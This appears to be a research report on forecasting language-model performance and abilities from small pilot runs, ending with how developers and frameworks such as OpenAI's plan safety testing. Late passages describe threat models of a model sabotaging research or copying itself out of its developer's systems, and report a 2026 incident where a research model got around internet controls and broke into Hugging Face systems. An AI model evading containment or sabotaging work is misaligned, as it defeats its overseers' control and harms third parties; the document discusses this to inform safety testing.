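Researchers can also rank datasets by the small models' results on the tests themselves. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how well this works by training 1,050 models on 25 datasets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination. The datasets differed in their sources and in how strictly they excluded duplicates and low-quality pages. The team then compared all 300 pairs of datasets by the billion-parameter models' average score on ten multiple-choice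 tests.

Models with 150 million parameters ranked about 80% of the 300 pairs correctly. Every model was trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so each of these small runs used only about 2% of the compute of a billion-parameter run. Some of the ranking errors are unavoidable, because chance also affects the billion-parameter target models. With some datasets, the scores of target models that differed only in their random seed had a standard deviation of up to two points on most tests.

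In theory, a developer could do better by training several sizes on each dataset and extrapolating the trends, because a ranking at one size will be wrong if one dataset overtakes another between that size and the target. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting such trends, and none gave better decisions than spending the same compute on models of a single size. Overtaking seems to have caused fewer problems than the errors added by extrapolation, at least for targets of a billion parameters. Those targets used only about 44 times as much compute as the 150-million-parameter models, and datasets are more likely to overtake one another when the target is much larger.

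The compute needed to rank datasets also varied widely by test. Small models could rank them for ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, with a hundred-thousandth of the target model's compute. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the only useful rankings came from partly trained copies of the target models.

Small models predicted the large models' rankings much better when they were scored by the average probability they gave to the correct answers, instead of by how many answers they got right. On five tests, including MMLU and the coding test HumanEval, this score predicted over 80% of the large models' accuracy rankings with 0.01% of their compute, which is roughly what a model of about 10 million parameters needs. Such a model can hardly write a working program, but the probability it gives to a correct one already shows which dataset is better for learning code. On two maths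 tests the score didn't help, and the small models' rankings stayed close to chance.

### How the learning rate can reverse a ranking

Magnusson and colleagues used the same settings for every dataset. But different datasets work best with different settings, and developers will tune the target model to the dataset they choose. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) accounted for this in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, which compared 23 datasets in more than 20,000 training runs and tuned the larger target models separately for each dataset.

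They found that small changes in the learning rate could reverse a result. In one comparison, a 125-million-parameter model did better on a popular web dataset at one common learning rate, and better on a version with fewer duplicates at a slightly higher one. To explain such reversals, they approximate the effect of one training step on the validation loss:

change in loss ≈ −η × a + ½ × η² × c

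Here η is the learning rate. The number a measures how far a step that helps on the training data also helps on the validation data, and c measures how quickly that benefit fades as the step gets longer. Suppose dataset P has a = 1 and c = 10, and dataset Q has a = 0.9 and c = 2. At a learning rate of 0.01, P lowers the loss slightly more than Q does (0.0095 against 0.0089). At 0.1, Q lowers it more (0.08 against 0.05).

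Wang's team recommend training proxy models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. They measured how closely small and large models agreed in ranking datasets with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was below 0.75 for all three types of small model at the usual learning rates, and rose above 0.92 at rates below 0.0001. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, decision accuracy rose from below about 78% to above about 88%. At the usual rates, picking only the top few datasets could leave the target model's loss more than 0.25 higher than necessary.

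The one-step formula explains why rankings change, but not why a tiny learning rate should give the right ranking. In the invented example, Q is the better dataset when each is trained at its ideal learning rate, so comparing them at a tiny rate would have led to the wrong choice. The team prove that tiny rates give the right order in a simplified type of network if it is wide enough. For real language models, they have only experimental evidence.

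Those experiments may favour the method somewhat. The main comparison used validation text from The Pile, and 10 of the 23 datasets were mixtures of The Pile's sources. With a tiny learning rate, the ranking mostly reflects how similar the training text is to the validation text, and a low loss on The Pile doesn't guarantee good test results. But the lower rates also improved the rankings on nearly all the separate tests the team tried. The largest target models had a billion parameters, and no run repeated any data.

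### Which tests are worth using

A test is useful for choosing between datasets if the differences it finds are larger than its random variation. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, turned this into a number that developers can calculate from their pilots:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score

noise = standard deviation of one model's last few scores during training / their average

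Suppose 25 small models score between 30% and 36% on a test. If a typical model's score varies by half a point between its last saved copies, the ratio of signal (the six-point spread between models) to noise is 12. If it varies by three points, the ratio is 2, and the ranking is mostly luck. Across the ten tests used in *DataDecide*, this ratio accounted for 63% of the variation in decision accuracy, but neither signal nor noise alone predicted it well.

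Heineman's team also compared each test's usual score with the average loss on its correct answers. This table gives decision accuracy when models with 150 million parameters predict the ranking at 1 billion:

| Test | Usual score | Loss on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 74% | 95% |
| ARC Challenge (hard science questions) | 83% | 95% |
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 89% | 92% |
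| PIQA (everyday physics) | 73% | 73% |
| Minerva MATH (competition maths) | 51% | 90% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 46% | 77% |

The gains in mathematics are less useful than they look. Heineman's team define decision accuracy by applying the same score to the small and large models, so the 90% means that small models can predict which large model will give correct solutions a higher probability, not which will solve more problems. When Magnusson and colleagues tried to predict the number of problems solved, their predictions were little better than chance. Developers choosing data for a maths model still lack a reliable small-scale test.

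Two other changes gave small improvements. Averaging the scores of each model's last few saved copies, instead of using only the final one's, raised decision accuracy on a 30-test average by 2.4 points. Keeping only the 16 MMLU subjects with the best signal-to-noise ratio raised decision accuracy on that exam by 2.6 points. This may have helped partly because many of the noisiest subjects contain wrong answer keys.

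### When the best choice changes with size

Better tests and settings don't help if the best choice for a small model is wrong for a large one. Wang and Kanamori (2026) found a clear case of this in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, which examines how many times a developer with only a little text on a specialised subject should repeat it. They took 100 million tokens of such text, mixed them with general web pages in a fixed proportion of four to one, and varied the number of passes. More passes also meant longer training.

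Training for 16 passes over mathematical text gave a lower loss than 8 passes at 50 million parameters, but a higher loss at 80 million. With Wikipedia text, 36 passes gave a lower loss than 24 at 35 million parameters, but a higher loss at 80 million. At 520 million parameters, 8 passes over the mathematical text gave a loss about 0.5 lower than 16 did, with half the training. This happened with all twelve random seeds, so luck doesn't explain the mathematics result. Training for only 4 passes gave a worse model than training for 8.

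The researchers describe the reversal with two opposing effects. More training lowers the loss, but repeating the same text eventually raises the loss on new text of the same kind, and this harm grows with model size. In their simplest formula, r is the number of passes, N is the number of parameters, and A, B and P are constants, with a separate A for each model size:

loss = A + B/√r + P × N × r

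The loss is lowest when the number of passes is r = (B / 2PN)^(2/3), so a model ten times larger should make about a fifth as many passes. The formula is right that larger models should make fewer passes, but it overstates the reduction. When the researchers fitted it to small models trained on the mathematical text, it predicted that 4 passes would be best at 520 million parameters, but 8 was better.

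A shortlist was more reliable than a single prediction. Before training any models at 520 million parameters, the researchers looked at how the penalty for each number of passes changed across models with 35, 50 and 80 million parameters, and kept the three most promising options. For both medical papers and court decisions, this shortlist included the best of the seven options tested, which was not among the three best at 80 million parameters. Testing only the shortlist at the larger size would take about 66% less compute than testing all seven options there, even including the small runs.

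Whether larger models prefer more or less repetition depends on the training budget. In this study, the amount of text did not grow with the model, so the 520-million-parameter model had only about two tokens per parameter at its best setting. Wang and Kanamori cite another study that kept tokens per parameter fixed and found that larger models preferred slightly more repetition. Developers should therefore scale the amount of text with model size in their pilots the same way they will in the final run.

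### Which decisions small runs can settle

| Decision | How well small runs settle it | What improves the result |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two designs to use, with the same data | Well, at or near the sizes tested | Trying hundreds of configurations per size and comparing the trends |
| Whether a design will overtake its rival at a much larger size | Poorly, because the fitted curves can point either way | A larger run |
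| How many experts to use | Loss is a good guide for factual recall but a poor one for mathematics | Testing mathematics on models large enough to do some of it |
| Weight decay for a model that will be fine-tuned | Often wrongly, if judged by pretraining loss | Fine-tuning the pilots before comparing them |
| Which dataset is best for general knowledge tests | About 80% of pairs right with 2% of the compute | Low learning rates and the probability of correct answers |
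| Which dataset is best for solving maths problems | Little better than chance | Pilots large enough to solve some problems |
| How often to repeat scarce text | Poorly from one size | A shortlist based on trends across several sizes |

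## Can an ability be forecast before any small model shows it?

Most successful forecasts so far, including those from OpenAI and Apple, relied on small models that could already do a little of the task. Forecasting is hardest when every model a developer can afford to train scores zero on the task, or no better than guessing. Researchers have looked for earlier signals in very rare successes, in small models trained on the task, in how small models process expert solutions, and in the order in which models learn skills.

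### Counting very rare successes

A model may score zero on a test only because the test allowed too few attempts. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) estimated success rates by letting a model retry each question until it had succeeded once or twice, up to about 100,000 attempts, and then dividing successes by attempts. A model that first succeeds on attempt 20,000 has an estimated rate of 0.005% and would almost certainly score zero on an ordinary test.

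They trained models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and fitted this curve to their success rates:

−ln(success rate) = c / N^α

N is the number of parameters, which takes the place of training compute in OpenAI's similar formula for GPT-4, and c and α come from the fit. A single curve fits poorly when a model nearly always solves the easy questions and almost never solves the hard ones, so the team also fitted a separate curve to each question and averaged the forecasts. For questions with too few successes, they used the model's loss on the correct answer to estimate the success rate. They then compared both kinds of forecast with a model of 2.4 billion parameters:

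| Test | Training text | Actual success rate | Forecast from one curve | Forecast from a curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | Code | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval | Code and general text | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding | Code and general text | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Emoji Movie (naming a film from emojis) | Code and general text | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

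Hu and colleagues highlight the first row, where the forecast was within 0.05% of the true value. The other forecasts from separate curves missed by 2% to 19% of the true value, which is still good for such low rates. But training text grew in proportion to model size, so the target model needed only about 2.6 times the compute of the largest small model. The target model also failed on at least 94% of attempts. The experiment shows that tiny success rates can grow predictably, but it doesn't show that the curve would hold until the model became competent.

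On some tasks, the formula would have led to forecasts that were too low. The team tried eight tasks in which the model had to pick up an unusual pattern from examples in its prompt. On five of them, success rates rose faster with size than the formula allows. On the other three, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded, even in 100,000 attempts. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, which improve at different speeds. With invented numbers, a crude shortcut and a general method might have these success rates:

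| Relative model size | Shortcut | General method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09% | 0.0006% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 1.2% | 15% |

A developer whose pilot models were all too small for the general method to matter would forecast 1.2% for the largest model instead of 15%. Hu and colleagues found that this idea fitted their results better than the original formula, but they did not look for the mechanisms inside the models.

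Repeated sampling works only if a program can check the answers and if lucky guesses are very rare. The team had to drop films whose titles are common words, such as "It", because a model could guess them by luck. On a multiple-choice test, lucky guesses hide any small improvement.

Wu and Lo (2024) proposed sorting the questions in multiple-choice tests by difficulty. As Berti and colleagues describe it, as models grew, scores on hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on easy ones rose, dipped and rose again. The two trends cancelled out for a while, so the average looked flat. Fitting separate curves to the easy and hard questions gave better forecasts than a single S-shaped curve. However, the method sorted the questions and located the jump using results that a real forecaster would not have.

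### Training small models on the task first

A developer can also try to make the ability appear early. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, fine-tuned small models on examples of a task and found that they began to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss, meaning that weaker models could now do it. More examples moved the threshold further. The team described each model's score like this:

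score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

L is the model's pretraining loss, and E is the threshold. While L is above E, the score stays at B, the level of guessing. Below E, it rises in a straight line with slope A. The threshold depends on D, the number of fine-tuning examples:

E = k × (ln D)^α + C

The constants come from the fit. To forecast the threshold for a model without fine-tuning, the team set D to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt. Suppose the threshold is a loss of 2.2 with 6,400 fine-tuning examples, 2.1 with 800 and 2.0 with 100. Each eightfold cut in the number of examples lowers the threshold by 0.1, so a model that sees about 12 examples in its prompt should begin to succeed at a loss of about 1.9.

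Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to partly trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter model from OpenLLaMA, an open model family, and used the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models to find the true thresholds. On all four benchmarks, the forecast was within 0.1 of the true loss. They then removed the more heavily trained copies from the fit to see how early a forecast could succeed. The earliest successful forecasts used copies trained with less compute than the models that first showed the ability, by a factor of 4.3 on MMLU, 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA. They note that this falls far short of OpenAI's thousandfold extrapolation for tasks that small models could already partly do.

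They also made a forecast for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, that nobody could check. The largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of the problems. The team forecast that Llama 2 models would start to improve at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. The predicted loss threshold was only about 0.15 below the 70-billion model's loss, so an error of 0.1, which the team counted as a success in its other tests, could make the predicted model size wrong by a factor of two or three.

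It remains unclear why fine-tuning moves the threshold. Fine-tuning might uncover an ability the model already has, as nost suggested for earlier models, or it might speed up a change that further pretraining would have produced.

### Scoring how a small model reads a good solution

More recent methods mostly replace a small model's accuracy with another measurement. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, had a strong model write out its reasoning for each problem and measured how well a small model predicted that text, token by token. The small model doesn't have to find the solution, only to find each step unsurprising when it comes. Their method, rBridge, gives more weight to tokens that the strong model was confident about:

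weighted error on a token = w × −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the small model gave the token, and w is the strong model's confidence in the token, rescaled to between 0 and 1. The weights are meant to make mathematical steps count more than line breaks or headings.

The team tested rBridge on six benchmarks, including GSM8K and HumanEval, with a 1-billion-parameter model and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on the same text. They compared copies of the two that had seen equal amounts of text. In this table, R² is the share of the variation in the large model's score that the small model's measurement accounted for:

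| What they measured in the small model | Average R² | Average error in the large model's score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.30 | 3.7 |
| Accuracy after fine-tuning (four benchmarks) | 0.29 | 5.1 |
| Loss on the benchmark's own answers | 0.49 | 5.2 |
| Loss on the strong model's reasoning | 0.87 | 1.5 |
| The same with weights (rBridge) | 0.87 | 1.4 |

Nearly all the gain came from the strong model's reasoning, and the weights added little. Koh and colleagues think the reasoning works better than a benchmark's answers because it resembles the continuous text small models learn from, whereas the answers can be short or oddly formatted.

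Fine-tuning gave a lower R² than plain accuracy on all four benchmarks where the team could compare them. This suggests that fine-tuning alone does not give such a small model a useful score. It does not refute Snell's method, which fits a shifting threshold to many amounts of fine-tuning data.

Koh's team needed scores from the large model to convert the small model's measurement into a forecast of accuracy. They fitted each curve to some of the paired copies and tested it on the others, so they already knew that the large model could do the tasks. A developer who has never trained a large model could see the small model's loss on the reasoning improve, but would not know how much it must improve before the large model starts solving problems. In an experiment that partly addressed this, the team fitted the curves on one training dataset and used them to forecast a 7-billion-parameter model's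 scores on another. The average error was 2.5 points over five benchmarks, though the CommonsenseQA forecast missed by almost 10. The method still required one large model trained on the first dataset.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) extended the idea from one measurement to 80 in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. As a model reads an expert's solution, they record, for example, how uncertain the model is and how often the expert's next token is among its top five guesses. They then average these measurements in various ways, such as by giving rare tokens more weight. The method needs only the text of the solution, so a human can write the solution.

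They used the measurements to rank 18 finished models on six hard reasoning benchmarks. They used four benchmarks to learn how to combine the measurements and tested the combination on the other two, repeating this for every split. The predicted rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true ones, compared with 0.36 for loss on web text and 0.33 for rBridge. Koh's team had designed rBridge to link small and large models with the same training, so ranking unrelated models was a harder test than the one Koh's team had used.

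Patel and colleagues also used early copies of a 7-billion-parameter model to forecast its accuracy after 18 times more training. Over ten multiple-choice tests, the average error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast based on loss and 5.5 for one based on compute. The new method was the most accurate on only five of the ten tests, but it avoided the largest errors. The tests, which included HellaSwag and ARC, were fairly easy. For the hard reasoning benchmarks, the team extrapolated only the measurements, over about four times more compute, and did not forecast accuracy. It is therefore still unknown whether the method can predict the first successes on a hard task.

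### Borrowing evidence from other developers' models

A developer with only a few pilots can still use results from hundreds of public models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard benchmarks. Three underlying ability scores accounted for about 97% of the differences between models. The first reflected general ability, the second mainly reasoning and the third mainly programming. Within a family, general ability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, but some families gained more from the same compute than others.

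To forecast a new task, Ruan and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve to the three scores:

score on the task = S-curve(a + b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + b₃s₃)

The s values are a model's three ability scores, and a and the b values are fitted. They tested this on four tasks that Wei's team had listed as emergent, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. Curves fitted to weaker models predicted the performance of stronger ones much better than training compute did. Performance that seems to jump when only five models cover a huge range of sizes often followed a steep but smooth curve when dozens of models were included.

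The team published its formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models. The forecasts held up even for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with about 450 times more compute than the usual limit for the models used to fit the formulas. But each forecast relied partly on the new model's own scores on standard benchmarks. Before training a model, a developer would have to forecast those scores too, which adds another source of error.

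The method also needs some models that do slightly better than chance on the new task, so it cannot forecast an ability that no model shows yet. It can still help a developer whose own pilot models lack the ability, because another developer's model may already show the first signs of it.

### The order in which models learn skills

If models learn skills in a consistent order, a model's current skills give some indication of what it will learn next. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether the order is consistent by giving 91 simple tasks to partly trained copies of models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They recorded when each model first reached 80% accuracy on each task, then compared the orders across 45 pairs of models. The average correlation was 0.81, and no pair was below 0.64, even though some of the models had very different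 training data. Models learned copying first, then simple changes to letters and words, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and later multi-step arithmetic.

Some tasks combined others. For example, one asked for the "-ing" form of a verb in capitals, so "run" became "RUNNING". In 54 of 76 cases, the combined task appeared no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 cases it appeared before one part, and in three it appeared before both. All three involved giving a phrase's first letter.

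A developer could use such a list to predict when a model will learn a combined task. If a model in training has learned both to form "-ing" verbs and to write in capitals, it will probably learn to do both together soon, even if it still scores zero on the combined task. Liu and colleagues suggest tracking whether a model is ahead of or behind schedule. But a model that hasn't learned one of the parts may still learn the combined task soon, since many cases broke the rule. The checkpoints were also about 20 billion tokens apart, so a combined task that appeared at the same checkpoint as its parts counted as following the rule, even though a developer would have had no warning.

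The correlation also depends on the choice of threshold. When the team defined learning a task as reaching a fixed share of each model's own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.5. Under that definition, a weak model can appear to learn a task early because its best score is low.

Liu and colleagues also predicted how accuracy on a combined task changed during training without using the model's results on that task. They compared the model's internal activity on it with its activity on other tasks, and assumed that accuracy would change in similar ways on similar tasks. The predictions accounted for roughly 68% to 84% of the variation. The method estimates accuracy at each point in training from the other tasks' accuracy at the same point, so it does not forecast later accuracy. It also measures internal activity only on questions that the model answers correctly, so a developer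 could not apply it to a skill that the model still lacks entirely.

### An early sign inside the model

Even if models learn skills in a reliable order, that order is not enough to predict when a model will learn each one. Baherwani and colleagues found that the timing also depends on the random seed. To forecast it for a particular run, a developer needs evidence from that run.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, found an early sign of the ability to continue a repeated sequence. This ability depends on the same two kinds of attention head that Baherwani's team observed, and the simpler one, which attends to the previous token, usually forms first. In 30 small models with the same settings but different seeds, the simpler head signaled the ability about 975 steps before it appeared, or roughly 15% of the training up to that point. A sudden fall in training loss also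 predicted which runs would learn first, but only about 50 steps ahead.

Howe fixed the forecasting rule in advance and tested it on two new setups with ten runs each. The ability appeared within the forecast window in 19 of the 20 runs. The rule failed when the training settings changed. Halving either the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled the gap between the warning and the ability. A proportional rule worked better. Across 80 runs, the ability typically took about 1.19 times as many steps to appear as the warning did.

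Unlike most of the other studies, this one tested for false alarms, using models blocked from learning the ability. In a simple artificial language, the warning sign never appeared in these models. Howe then designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful for another reason, and the warning sign appeared in all ten blocked models. The false alarms disappeared when the test required an early improvement in copying as well as the simpler head. In the models that did learn the ability, this stricter test still predicted it about 1,900 steps ahead.

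### Every method starts with a named ability

The methods differ in what a forecaster must already have, and none has shown that it can reliably forecast a hard ability far in advance:

| Method | What the forecaster needs | What researchers have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Questions with answers that a program can check | Success rates with about 2.6 times more compute |
| Fine-tuning | Examples of the task to train on | Thresholds with 1.9 to 4.3 times more compute |
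| rBridge | A strong model's solutions and some large-model scores | Links between models of 1 billion and up to 32 billion parameters |
| Proxy metrics | Expert solutions and some known test results | Accuracy on easy tests after 18 times more training |
| Many public models | Benchmark scores, with some models above chance on the task | Scores of much stronger models, given their other scores |
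| Order of skills | A list of skills that earlier models have learned | A likely order, without dates |
| Precursor inside the model | A known mechanism and its early sign | One copying ability, about 15% of a run ahead |

In nearly all of these tests, some existing model already had the ability, so the researchers knew it would eventually appear. That makes it hard to judge how often the methods would predict an ability that never appears. Only Howe measured this directly, and the result depended heavily on the training language.

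Evaluators can name many of the dangers they worry about. Snell and colleagues mention deception, biological risks and malicious software. Forecasting one of these by fine-tuning requires turning it into a task with training examples, and rBridge and the proxy metrics require good solutions. Examples and solutions are both much easier to produce for school mathematics than for deceiving a person over several weeks.

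None of these methods can forecast an ability that nobody has thought of. To forecast that GPT-3 would translate after seeing a few examples in its prompt, a researcher would have had to think of testing a model that way. A longer list of tasks makes such surprises less likely, but even Liu's 91 tasks cover only skills that the researchers chose to include. Once someone has discovered an unexpected ability, Ruan's method can help estimate how it will grow. In one experiment by Ruan's team, results from 12 well-chosen public models gave nearly the same forecasts as results from all 47.

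## How should developers and regulators plan around results from small trials?

Nobody can yet reliably forecast a hard ability far in advance, so developers often have to decide what to do after a small trial finds nothing. The right decision depends on how likely the trial was to succeed if the method works at full size.

### What a negative result is worth

Suppose a developer thinks a new training method has a 30% chance of working on the target model. If it would work there, the pilot has a 40% chance of showing it. If it wouldn't, the pilot still has a 10% chance of giving a misleading success. For 100 methods like this, the expected results are:

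| | Works at full size | Doesn't work at full size | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot succeeds | 12 | 7 | 19 |
| Pilot fails | 18 | 63 | 81 |

Of the 81 methods that fail in the pilot, 18 (22%) would have worked. A failed pilot should therefore lower the developer's estimate of the chance that a method works only from 30% to 22%. If the pilot's sensitivity, the share of working methods it detects, were 90% instead of 40%, it would miss only 3 of the 30 working methods, and a failure would lower the estimate to about 5%. A developer who doesn't know a pilot's sensitivity can't tell whether a failure is a reason to reject the method.

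Repeating an insensitive trial helps only if the failures have separate causes. Five independent failures would lower the belief to about 5%. But if all five pilots failed because their models were too small, the last four failures add no evidence and the belief should stay at 22%.

A developer can estimate a pilot's sensitivity by running it on methods that already work at full size. If the pilot detects 8 out of 20, the estimate is 40%, but with so few methods the true figure could easily be anywhere from 20% to 60%. After a failed pilot, the developer's belief that a method works at full size would then be between 16% and 28%. The 40% estimate is also likely to be too high, because most methods in use today passed a pilot. Methods that a pilot wrongly rejected never got a full-size run, so they are missing from the sample.

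### What companies spend on experiments

Experiments already take up most of the computing that companies buy for research and development. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on this computing in 2024, of which only about a tenth paid for the final training runs of released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, added two Chinese companies that had published their spending when they went public:

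| Company | Period | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on a rough estimate for its Hailuo models, and would be about 12% without them. Some of the remaining money went to generating training data, basic research and models that the companies never released, rather than to pilots. Denain and Wu point out that chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending.

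OpenAI's spending has grown quickly since then. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI would spend $9 billion on computing for research and development in 2025. In 2026 OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on computing of all kinds, roughly three times its 2025 total, according to Epoch AI. The $50 billion includes the cost of serving customers, so it doesn't show how much is left for experiments.

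### A second chance for ideas that fail

A developer with a large experiment budget can afford to retry some failed ideas on a larger model. A run with a tenth of the final model's parameters and a tenth of its training text takes about 1% of the compute. If a company spends nine times as much on experiments as on final runs, as OpenAI did in 2024, 5% of its experiment budget would pay for about 45 of these mid-sized runs per final run.

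Whether a failed method is worth retesting in a mid-sized run depends on how sensitive the first trial was. Suppose the mid-sized run would detect 90% of working methods. A method that failed in the insensitive pilot still has a 22% chance of working, so the mid-sized run has about a 20% chance of showing that it works. The retest is worthwhile if the method would save more than 5% of the final run's compute. After a failure in the sensitive pilot, the retest has only about a 4% chance of finding a working method, so the method would have to save about 24% to justify it.

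Choosing some of these ideas at random also shows how many good ideas the small pilot has been rejecting, which a sample of methods already in use cannot show. DeepSeek, for example, would have lost its reinforcement learning method if it had stopped after its failed pilots.

False alarms cost money too. In the first table, 7 of the 19 successful pilots were misleading. Suppose the developer lowers the pass mark, so that the pilot detects 70% of working methods but also passes 40% of the others. Now 49 methods pass, and 28 of them don't work. The developer finds nine more good methods but has to run 30 more mid-sized tests, which together take about 30% of the compute of a final run. The extra tests could be worthwhile if the nine methods together save more compute than that. Lowering the pass mark would be a mistake if the developer skipped the mid-sized tests and put all 49 methods into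 the final run, because a single method that makes training unstable could ruin the model. A lenient pass mark therefore makes sense for small pilots, and a strict one for the last test before the final run.

### Which sizes to train

For a fixed budget, Lourie and colleagues expect a few well-separated model sizes to be far more informative than many similar ones. They also calculate how an error at each size affects the forecast. A scaling law is close to a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, so a small error near one end tilts the whole line. Suppose a developer trains models with 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion parameters and draws the best line through their losses, after subtracting the unavoidable minimum. If the loss at one size is 3% too high, the forecasts change as follows:

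| Size with the error | Change in the forecast for 10 billion parameters | Change in the forecast for 100 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | −2% | −3.5% |
| 100 million | +1% | +1% |
| 1 billion | +4% | +5.5% |

An error at the largest size distorts the prediction most, and one in the middle distorts it least. As the first row shows, a badly tuned small model looks too weak at its own size, but its high loss also makes the line steeper, so the developer will expect too much of the large model.

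The number of runs needed at each size depends on how hard the models are to tune. Lourie and colleagues expect the error from imperfect tuning to shrink with the number of random configurations tried, M:

error ∝ M^(−2/γ)

Here γ is the effective number of settings that matter near the best configuration. Cutting the error to a quarter takes twice as many runs if γ is 1, and 16 times as many if γ is 4. The researchers found that γ falls towards 1 as models grow, so small models need far more runs, but each of those runs also takes the least compute. They have worked out how to divide a budget on this basis but have not yet tried the full procedure.

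### Testing during training

The same reasoning applies to tests for dangerous abilities, but the acceptable risk is much lower. A developer who drops a method with a 5% chance of working loses at most one improvement, but a 5% chance that a model can help a novice make a biological weapon is far too high to ignore.

Tests just before release can also come too late. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by the research organisation METR, argues that such tests do nothing to catch a model that misbehaves during training or while its developer uses it internally. For example, a model could sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's computers. METR compares this with research on dangerous pathogens, where laboratories must take precautions long before there is a product to sell.

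In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI, a research model got around the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had no plans to release the model, according to the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A rule that required tests only before release would not have applied to it.

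Company safety policies now usually cover more than release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments that many of them share. Companies set out when and how often they will test a model, for example during training, before release and afterwards. They aim to test models in a way that does not underestimate their capabilities, and they describe conditions under which they would halt development. Earlier UK government guidance also recommended that companies set risk thresholds in advance and be ready to pause if the matching safeguards were not in place.

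### OpenAI's rules on forecasts and retesting

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows how one company turns these commitments into rules. It sets two thresholds each for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model that reaches "High" could significantly increase an existing danger, and needs safeguards before release. Safeguards are required even during development if a model reaches "Critical", meaning it could create a new kind of danger.

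If OpenAI's forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk before release, the company will test a checkpoint (a copy saved during training) under the framework. If a model seems likely to cross a threshold, OpenAI will start work on safeguards without waiting for a formal decision. But the rules don't specify how to make the forecasts or how accurate they must be, so a forecast based on trials too insensitive to detect a dangerous capability could leave a dangerous checkpoint untested.

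OpenAI also commits to testing in these cases:

- It plans to release a new frontier model.
- It has built an AI agent that is substantially more capable than earlier ones, even if only employees will use it.
- It changes how people can use an existing model, for example by letting them fine-tune it or download its parameters.
- An update or a smaller copy of a model turns out to be unexpectedly capable.

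A developer could also retest a model after a fixed increase in training compute, chosen by estimating how soon the model might reach a threshold. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it solves 50% of a set of hacking tasks, the latest checkpoint solves 30%, and the score has never risen by more than 5 points when compute doubled. At that rate, the model would need four more doublings to reach 50%, so testing again after two would leave a margin of two doublings. This schedule works for gradual improvement but could miss a sudden jump, so a developer would need to test more often on tasks where earlier models improved suddenly.

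Under the framework, OpenAI ordinarily takes no further measures for a smaller model trained to imitate a large one that it has judged to be below the High threshold, unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in ability. Inferring the small model's abilities from the large one's is safer than the reverse, because the small model learns mostly from a model that OpenAI has already tested. The inference would not hold if the small model also learned from a more capable one.

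OpenAI starts with automated tests for most models. If the scores stay below limits set in advance, its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, may conclude that the model is below the threshold and recommend no further action. In effect, a negative trial can clear a model. OpenAI aims for tests with high "recall" (sensitivity) but sets no minimum figure. It tries to make the tests demanding by using its best tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses. Even so, it treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

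OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, its compliance document for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Unlike the older framework, it depends on legal thresholds for training compute. Compute is a convenient trigger for regulators because a company can calculate it before training begins, but it is only a rough guide to ability. MiMo, for example, outscored a much larger model. For each model it approves, OpenAI must record why the risk is acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would make that judgment invalid. A regulator could use this record to decide when to ask for new tests.

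### Safety margins

A safety margin means acting before a test shows that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Under this approach, if a test is not sensitive enough to show that an ability is absent, the developer has to prepare as though the ability were present.

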